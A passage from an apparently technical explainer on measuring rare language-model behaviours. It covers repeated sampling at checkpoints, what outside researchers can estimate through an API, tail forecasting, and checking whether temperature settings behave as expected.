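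During the run, the evaluator samples the same 300 prompts again at regular checkpoints, so a change in the rate can't come from a change in the prompts. Grading the rollouts that training already generates would take less compute, but each batch contains different prompts, and some training systems drop prompts that the model always or never solves.

### What an outsider can measure

A researcher with only API access can still sample the same prompt many times at each temperature the provider allows, and calculate rates with confidence intervals. If the API reports why each output ended, the researcher can also count how many reached the length limit. The researcher needs as many samples as the developer would, so the main obstacle is cost. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, finding ten cases takes about 100,000 outputs.

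Tail forecasts are also possible from outputs alone. Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each prompt and used the observed rates in place of computed probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast of the highest rate was off by 0.17 on average, and it was right 75% of the time about whether that rate would exceed 0.5.

The researcher can test whether the temperature setting works as expected by repeating a question with a one-token answer several thousand times. If two answers have odds of 4 to 1 at T = 1, they should have odds of 16 to 1 at T = 0.5. A clear departure from those odds would suggest hidden truncation or some other processing. If the API returns log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, a few requests are enough.

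An outsider usually can't see the training prompts, the template, the rollout software or the checkpoint from before RL. A commercial API normally serves the finished model, possibly with filters that block some outputs, so sampling from it at T = 1 shows how the model behaves after training rather than before. For open models with a published training recipe, an outsider can download the starting checkpoint and carry out nearly the whole procedure.
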